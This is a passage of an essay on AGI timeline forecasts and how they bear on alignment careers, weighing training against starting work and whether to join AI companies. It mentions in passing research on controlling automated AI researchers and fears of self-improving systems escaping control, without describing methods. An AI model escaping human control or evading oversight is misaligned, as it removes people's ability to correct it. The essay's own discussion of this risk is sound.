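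Human work that guides the AI's research might become more valuable instead. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people should keep working on theory they can't hope to finish for decades. AI may be able to finish it, and will do so better if people have already worked out which questions matter. Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, replied that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. It takes time away from making existing systems safe, and an AI that starts from a mistaken theory might entrench the mistake.

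Chen and colleagues found that human ideas gave their agents no advantage, which supports Charbel-Raphaël's view. But they tested this on problems with a clear score, which theoretical work lacks.

### Why long timelines might deserve more work

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argued that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

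Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have a real effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at only one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Other slow projects can grow a great deal in that time. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people.

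The argument still has force if short timelines are likely. A project that will be too late with probability P keeps a fraction 1 − P of its value, so it must be more than 1/(1 − P) times as good to beat a project that pays off at once. That threshold is 1.25 at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, 2 at 50%, and 5 at 80%. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

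That calculation leaves out the advantage of working while few others do. Ord accepts that this advantage can matter more than the risk of being late. The calculation also compares projects at their usual value, although a project suited to today's world may be worth much less later. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different core technology and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Long timelines therefore favour training people and developing general ideas over research tied to one kind of model.

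### Why short timelines might deserve more

The opposing case concerns leverage, which is how much one more unit of work would improve the outcome if a given scenario happened. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, draws on two of Ryan Greenblatt's arguments that leverage is higher if AGI comes soon. The first is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. The second is that those who do work on it can target their work better, because they probably already know which companies, methods and political leaders will be involved.

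The post dates the scenarios by when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which may come well after AI research is fully automated. It takes Greenblatt's rough estimates of how those decisions are spread over time, multiplies them by leverage and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
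| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Leverage alone turns the least important period into the most important one. But the leverage figures come from a small internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post, they may be completely wrong. If leverage before 2029 were 1 instead of 3, that period's share would fall to 20%, and if it were 1/3, because there was almost no hope of success if AGI arrived that early, the share would be 8%.

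The 44% also shouldn't be a target for the whole field, because part of the threefold advantage comes from how few people are preparing for early arrival. The advantage would shrink as more people prepared. The weighted shares are more useful for deciding where the next few people should work.

MacAskill and Taylor object that such arguments are usually based only on how much the work reduces the risk of an AI takeover. The benefit also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. They estimate that such a future would be 29% to 54% better if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. So reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Very early automation makes it more likely that a few people will seize power, while if full automation doesn't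 happen until 2045, authoritarian governments are more likely to lead. MacAskill and Taylor say that they might have reached the opposite ranking on another day.

They think experienced researchers who can start immediately probably clear that bar and should concentrate on the 2027 scenario. For money, they favour dates closer to 2035, because new organisations can absorb only a limited amount of funding in a year or two. A longer wait gives funders time to build these organisations, and perhaps to hire unlimited numbers of AI researchers. Delaney also thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are slightly stronger, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 38% chance by the end of 2029 would plan for 2029, even if their median were years later.

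## What timelines imply for a career in alignment

A research field can prepare for both early and late AGI, but one person can usually do only one job at a time. People entering alignment also have to decide how long to train, and training that makes sense if AGI is ten years away may end too late if it is two years away. Career advisers disagree about the dates but give fairly similar advice, partly because experience and personal fit also matter.

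### What the advice assumes about dates

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave no date for AGI in the career advice he published in 2023, but he did limit how long people should spend on unrelated training. He thought a doctorate took so long that a student should look for a supervisor who would welcome work relevant to alignment. This advice makes sense if AGI is probably some years away but could arrive soon after the student graduates.

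Ngo thought a shortage of mentors was holding alignment back, so he advised newcomers to look for the best mentor they could find, even in another field, and to start experiments early. He wrote that deep learning research needs only first-year university mathematics and good programming, and that physicists and mathematicians often prepare for longer than they need to. He warned beginners against purely conceptual research, which he considered useless until somebody turns it into code or a proof.

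Around his 29th birthday, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research decided to plan his career as if he had four years before AGI was close enough to change what he should be doing, and three more before AI transformed the world (*A freshman year during the AI midgame*, 2023). He deliberately made the four years shorter than his median estimate, while the three were about what he expected. The four years end in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues now expect a SAR.

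Shlegeris regarded most alignment research in the first period as practice. In the second period, he expected to apply methods that already worked, probably at an AI company or in close contact with one. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research and 20% into learning things with no immediate use, and to do a little preparation for the second period. He hoped to become so expert on one problem that the head of alignment at an AI company would be delighted to hire him.

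80,000 Hours gives the most detailed timetable in *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, which estimates that AGI could arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow a good deal, because computing power and the research workforce can't keep growing so fast. It advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. It advises beginners to try for an entry-level job or a fellowship, and otherwise to spend one to three years building a useful skill.

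80,000 Hours recommends three years of training, even though it thinks AGI might be three to five years away, because it expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives. It therefore plans for a period of four to 15 years. Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, assumed nearly the opposite in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024). He advised people to concentrate on what has to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest. He allowed for perhaps one further year in which people and AI would work together, but did not think this changed his advice much.

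### What happens to someone who follows every update

Jurkovic has since changed his forecast twice. He defines AGI as a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3 years |
| February 2026 | End of 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | About 13 months |

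In 2024 he advised people to "speedrun everything". He suggested that someone planning to spend a year at an unrelated company to qualify for an AI company should consider applying to the AI company straight away. In February 2026 he moved his median later by two years because his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too high and AI had affected the world less than he expected. METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason he moved it back.

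Suppose a graduate changes her plans after each AGI forecast. In December 2024 she gives up a place on a two-year master's course and finds a junior research job. In February 2026 AGI seems nearly four years away, which leaves time for the course, so she resigns and enrols that September. Two months later the median forecast puts AGI before her graduation, so she would have done better to stay in her job.

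Jurkovic never advised anyone to do this. When he lengthened his timeline, he wrote that his recommendations still stood, and those for alignment researchers have hardly changed in two years. In 2024 he thought the main reason to do safety research was to control the AI agents that would later take over that research. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) still recommends that some people work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers, so someone already doing that work could have ignored all three forecasts.

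Jurkovic's advice to non-technical people is much more urgent now. He thinks most of them are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next six to twelve months, and that they should work for a pause or a drastic slowdown instead. They could try to persuade the AI companies to act without the government, or lobby California's state government for a law or executive order. He recommends lobbying in Washington only if there is an incident roughly ten times as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. He also thinks many technical people outside the companies should help prepare for a pause by measuring how far companies have automated their research or by investigating incidents.

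The deadline for a pause, between May and November 2027, depends on one person's median forecast, although the case for a pause does not. Someone who leaves a five-year project to meet that deadline is relying on a forecast that he lengthened by two years and then shortened by two years within 24 months.

### Starting now or training first

The expected date of AGI should affect whether someone starts alignment research now or trains first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can start now and do one unit of work a year, or train for four years and then do three units a year. Either way, they will have done six units after six years. Training first produces more work only if AGI takes longer than that.

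In general, if training takes k years and multiplies someone's output by m, it pays off when the time left is more than

mk / (m − 1)

80,000 Hours suggests that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. By this formula, the added productivity makes up for the year after 1.3/0.3, or about 4.3 years, which is near the bottom of the organisation's range of four to 15 years.

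Since nobody knows how much time is left, the person has to average over several cases.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Units from starting now | Units from training first | Value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 years | 40% | 6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 16 years | 30% | 16 | 36 | 0.1 |

If every unit is worth the same, training wins easily, by 13.2 to 7.8. But the work may well have more leverage if AGI comes early. With the values in the last column, each option scores 2.04:

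- Starting now: 0.3 × 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 16 × 0.1
- Training first: 0 + 0.4 × 6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 36 × 0.1

If the chances change to 40%, 40% and 20%, starting now is better, by 2.08 to 1.68. So a shift of ten percentage points from late to early arrival can settle a close decision. But such a shift doesn't always justify changing course, because switching can mean losing work. With the new chances, losing a year of work at the start subtracts 0.58, so a switch that wasted more than about eight months would cancel the advantage.

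What happens after AGI matters just as much. If people can still do useful work for three years after AGI in every case, training comes out ahead, 4.5 to 3.8, even with the higher chance of early arrival. A student who agrees with 80,000 Hours about the period after AGI should be more willing to train than one who agrees with Jurkovic, even if both expect AGI at the same time.

The example understates the value of starting now because it assumes that people learn nothing at work. If the person who starts now reaches two units a year after four years in the job, and the chances and values stay the same, starting now comes out ahead, 2.72 to 2.04. This is a strong argument for a job or fellowship with a good mentor, which lets people learn while they contribute.

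Whether a student should finish also depends on what the training provides. If their skill grows evenly over the four years, finishing always takes six more years to become worthwhile, however much of the course they have completed, so they might as well leave when a good job comes up. If most of the benefit comes from the qualification at the end, finishing takes only 18 more months to become worthwhile for a student in the last year, who should nearly always stay.

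### A student, an engineer and a researcher

In a May 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Benjamin Todd described three possibilities: AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030, AI companies don't automate their research until the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. He thinks people with established careers can focus on the first, but students should usually prepare for the second, because someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help ten or even a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

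In Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview, Todd considers when a person's own impact will peak. His answer is roughly the year when their ability stops growing fast enough to offset the falling leverage of the work. If leverage falls by 20% a year, their impact keeps rising as long as they become more than 25% more useful each year. That is likely for a student but unlikely for someone with a decade of experience.

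The formula for training gives the same ranking, again with invented figures.

| Person | Training | Effect on output | Time needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 4 years | Three times as much | 6 years |
| Mid-career engineer | 6 months | Twice as much | 1 year |
| Working alignment researcher | 1 year | 10% more | 11 years |

The student should apply for junior jobs and fellowships now, and train if no offer comes. The student would contribute little if AGI arrived in two years, so preparing for a later date gives up less than it would for an experienced person. Ord's list of things that can produce good results after several years, published by Forethought, includes finishing a doctorate. Following Ngo's advice about supervisors makes the doctorate safer, because students who work on alignment contribute before they graduate.

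The case for retraining is clearest for engineers, because half a year of it is worthwhile even if AGI is two years away. Todd says many people have made dramatic moves into the field within months. He suggests asking people at a chosen organisation what would make someone the best possible candidate in three months. A small piece of real work also helps, because employers can judge it directly.

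Working researchers have little reason to stop for more training, but they may have reason to change what they work on. A commenter on Ord's essay argues that most labour, weighted by quality, should focus on short timelines. The commenter gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AGI comes later.

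A researcher can also keep learning without leaving a job, as Shlegeris planned to do. Someone who spends a fifth of the week learning must become 25% more productive in the remaining time to get as much done as before. General reading is unlikely to produce that gain, but learning to direct AI agents could produce a far larger one.

Personal fit may matter more than any of this. Ngo thinks the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs most other differences between jobs in AGI safety. 80,000 Hours guesses that people can achieve at least ten times as much in a path that really suits them, and would rather someone did excellent work on something else for two years than mediocre work on AI for four. These are experienced advisers' impressions, and no published measurements support them. But even if the true factor is only three, a student who hates programming shouldn't become an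 alignment engineer just because a forecast changed. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) also accepts that some people who want to do as much good as possible should work on something other than AI.

### How many jobs there are

80,000 Hours estimates that only "a few thousand" people, and certainly fewer than 10,000, work full time on the risks from advanced AI. The estimate includes policy, security and communications as well as alignment research, so there must be fewer alignment researchers. Its guide counts hundreds of jobs, most of them not technical, at organisations that address these risks.

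In 2024 a reader asked Jurkovic why anyone should feel they could affect the outcome if AGI was so close. He replied that a near date leaves less time, but also means each new person makes a larger relative difference. In the logarithmic model from the previous section, each doubling of effort adds about five percentage points to the chance of success. On that model, one person who joins 3,000 others and works for as long as they do raises that chance by about one in 40,000. Many people would give up a career for an increase of that size if success meant preventing human extinction.

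A small field can still be hard to enter. Todd warned in May 2026 that many of the jobs were very competitive. At the same time, METR had about 30 projects it considered worth doing but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. METR can be short of staff despite the competition for jobs because it needs technical people who could earn enormous salaries at AI companies, and most applicants could not.

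Qureshi, who interviewed Todd, lists operations, communications and policy among the ways people without a technical background can help. Todd says many organisations report shortages in operations, which covers management, hiring and accounting. An experienced manager might therefore do more for alignment by running a research group's office than by retraining as a junior researcher.

Competition also changes how much an applicant contributes by taking a job. If the applicant would do 1.0 units of work a year and the runner-up would do 0.9, the employer gains only 0.1 by hiring the applicant. If the role would otherwise stay empty, the gain is the full 1.0. Where there are many applicants, this makes fit matter more and being turned down matter less. The calculation leaves out what the runner-up does next, which might also be useful.

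People who don't get a job in the field can still contribute. Todd thinks donations are underrated, since an organisation like METR could use the money to pay for better staff and more computing power.

### Whether AI is replacing junior researchers

Todd expects many organisations to have fewer junior staff and more managers who each oversee many AI agents, but he was talking about office work in general. The direct evidence about research comes from the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents tuned training methods cheaply and did the engineering, but did not do all of a researcher's job.

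Newcomers have traditionally learned by doing this kind of work. Ngo recommended repeating the experiments in published papers, because doing so teaches people to write an algorithm, find its faults and interpret the results. Replication is still good practice, but employers have less reason to pay for it. Someone who hopes to be paid while learning will need to offer something else as well.

Automating part of a job doesn't always reduce the number of people who do it. Todd gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time on images and whose numbers have grown even though AI can read many scans. A research group with 30 projects waiting might likewise use faster researchers to finish more projects instead of hiring fewer people. But the group could also prefer one senior researcher with a hundred AI agents over five beginners.

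The change could be sudden. Todd describes a case in which AI's share of a job grows eightfold each year, from 0.5% in the first year to 4% in the second and 32% in the third, so that AI could do all of it in the fourth. If junior research follows that pattern, a student who starts a three-year course when AI does 4% of the work might graduate after AI can do all of it, so healthy recruitment in 2026 would be poor evidence about recruitment in 2029.

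The safest skills to learn are the ones that current agents lack, especially good judgment about tests and results. A newcomer could practise by designing new tests, finding errors in papers written by AI, and deciding which results are worth a second experiment. In 2023 Shlegeris already thought of his own expertise as preparation for leading a research group of AIs.

### Whether to join an AI company

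Many of the best-placed alignment jobs are at the companies building AGI, and 80,000 Hours calls it a difficult question whether to take one. Some people think nobody worried about AI should work there. A new employee could help the company build AGI sooner, which would leave everyone else less time. Even safety work can do this. RLHF began as alignment research and helped turn language models into products people wanted to use.

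A rough calculation shows how much harm speeding up AGI might do. Suppose 2,000 people at the leading company make its models more capable, and each contributes equally. Over five years, one of them brings AGI forward by about 0.9 days. If 3,000 people work on AI risk, each loses 0.9 days, for a total of about seven and a half years of work. That is more than the five years the employee could have given to safety. An alignment researcher whose work speeds up the company a tenth as much as that employee's takes about nine months of work from the field.

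These figures are invented and could be too high or too low. If the company would have hired someone just as good, the employee causes much less harm. But the lost days come at the end, when the field has the best models to study, so they may be worth more than earlier ones. The calculation suggests that people worried about timelines should be much more reluctant to take a job in capabilities research than one in alignment, even at the same company.

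People who favour joining AI companies reply that alignment work has to reach the people who train the models. In 2024, Jurkovic advised outside researchers to multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company will use it. By that rule, an outsider's project with a 10% chance of being used has to be nine times as important to match an insider's project with a 90% chance. He thinks insiders can also help by giving independent evaluators access and time. Some people on 80,000 Hours' side of the debate want cautious staff at even the most reckless companies, while others would rather strengthen the most responsible one.

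Insiders can also press for caution together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Their statement carries more weight because they work on the systems they are worried about. They also acknowledge that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which limits what employees can achieve from within. OpenAI publicly backed its Superalignment team but still didn't give the team the computing power it had promised.

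Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was quitting the industry because he feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Researchers at independent organisations can now sometimes get inside knowledge of an AI company. METR's staff, for example, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic without working for it. Someone who does join a company could decide beforehand what would make them leave, such as a move from alignment to capabilities research or a broken promise about computing power. Setting such a limit is harder after several years of high pay and friendships at work.

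### Plans that survive a wrong date

Mowshowitz says a plan should work whether AGI arrives early or late. The same applies to careers, and the range of expert opinion is a good reason to want one that works in either case. In their debate with Patel, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

Taken literally, this test is too strict for a student. It would rule out almost any course of study, because the course would be useless if superintelligence arrived in 2027. Society needs a plan for 2027, but not every 19-year-old has to be part of it. A reasonable version for one person is to do something useful in the next year, provided it doesn't greatly damage their prospects for the following ten.

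Reversible steps make it easier to choose a career when timelines are uncertain. 80,000 Hours suggests making a best guess, trying it for three to twelve months, and then reconsidering. Some fellowships last three months, long enough for such a trial. A student who can defer a university place should usually do that before considering giving it up. An engineer might ask for unpaid leave before resigning, and a researcher could spend three months on a project that would be useful if AGI arrives early, without abandoning a longer one.

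Overwork is harder to reverse. Someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 45 gains the equivalent of four months' work over a year, if the extra hours are as productive as the rest. A six-month breakdown wipes out the gain. Before he chose his four-year plan, Shlegeris had spent much of a year feeling exhausted and rushed, and he guessed that this had made him less productive. Even for a three-year timeline, Jurkovic advised people to protect their health, since they will need to be in good shape when progress is fastest.

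It also helps to set a date to review a career decision. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. He worried that AGI might always seem imminent. "Feels much the same" is vague, so a researcher would do better to choose a measurement. For example, someone who left a long project because of METR's report could plan to return to it if Anthropic's rate of progress has fallen back towards its old level by mid-2027.
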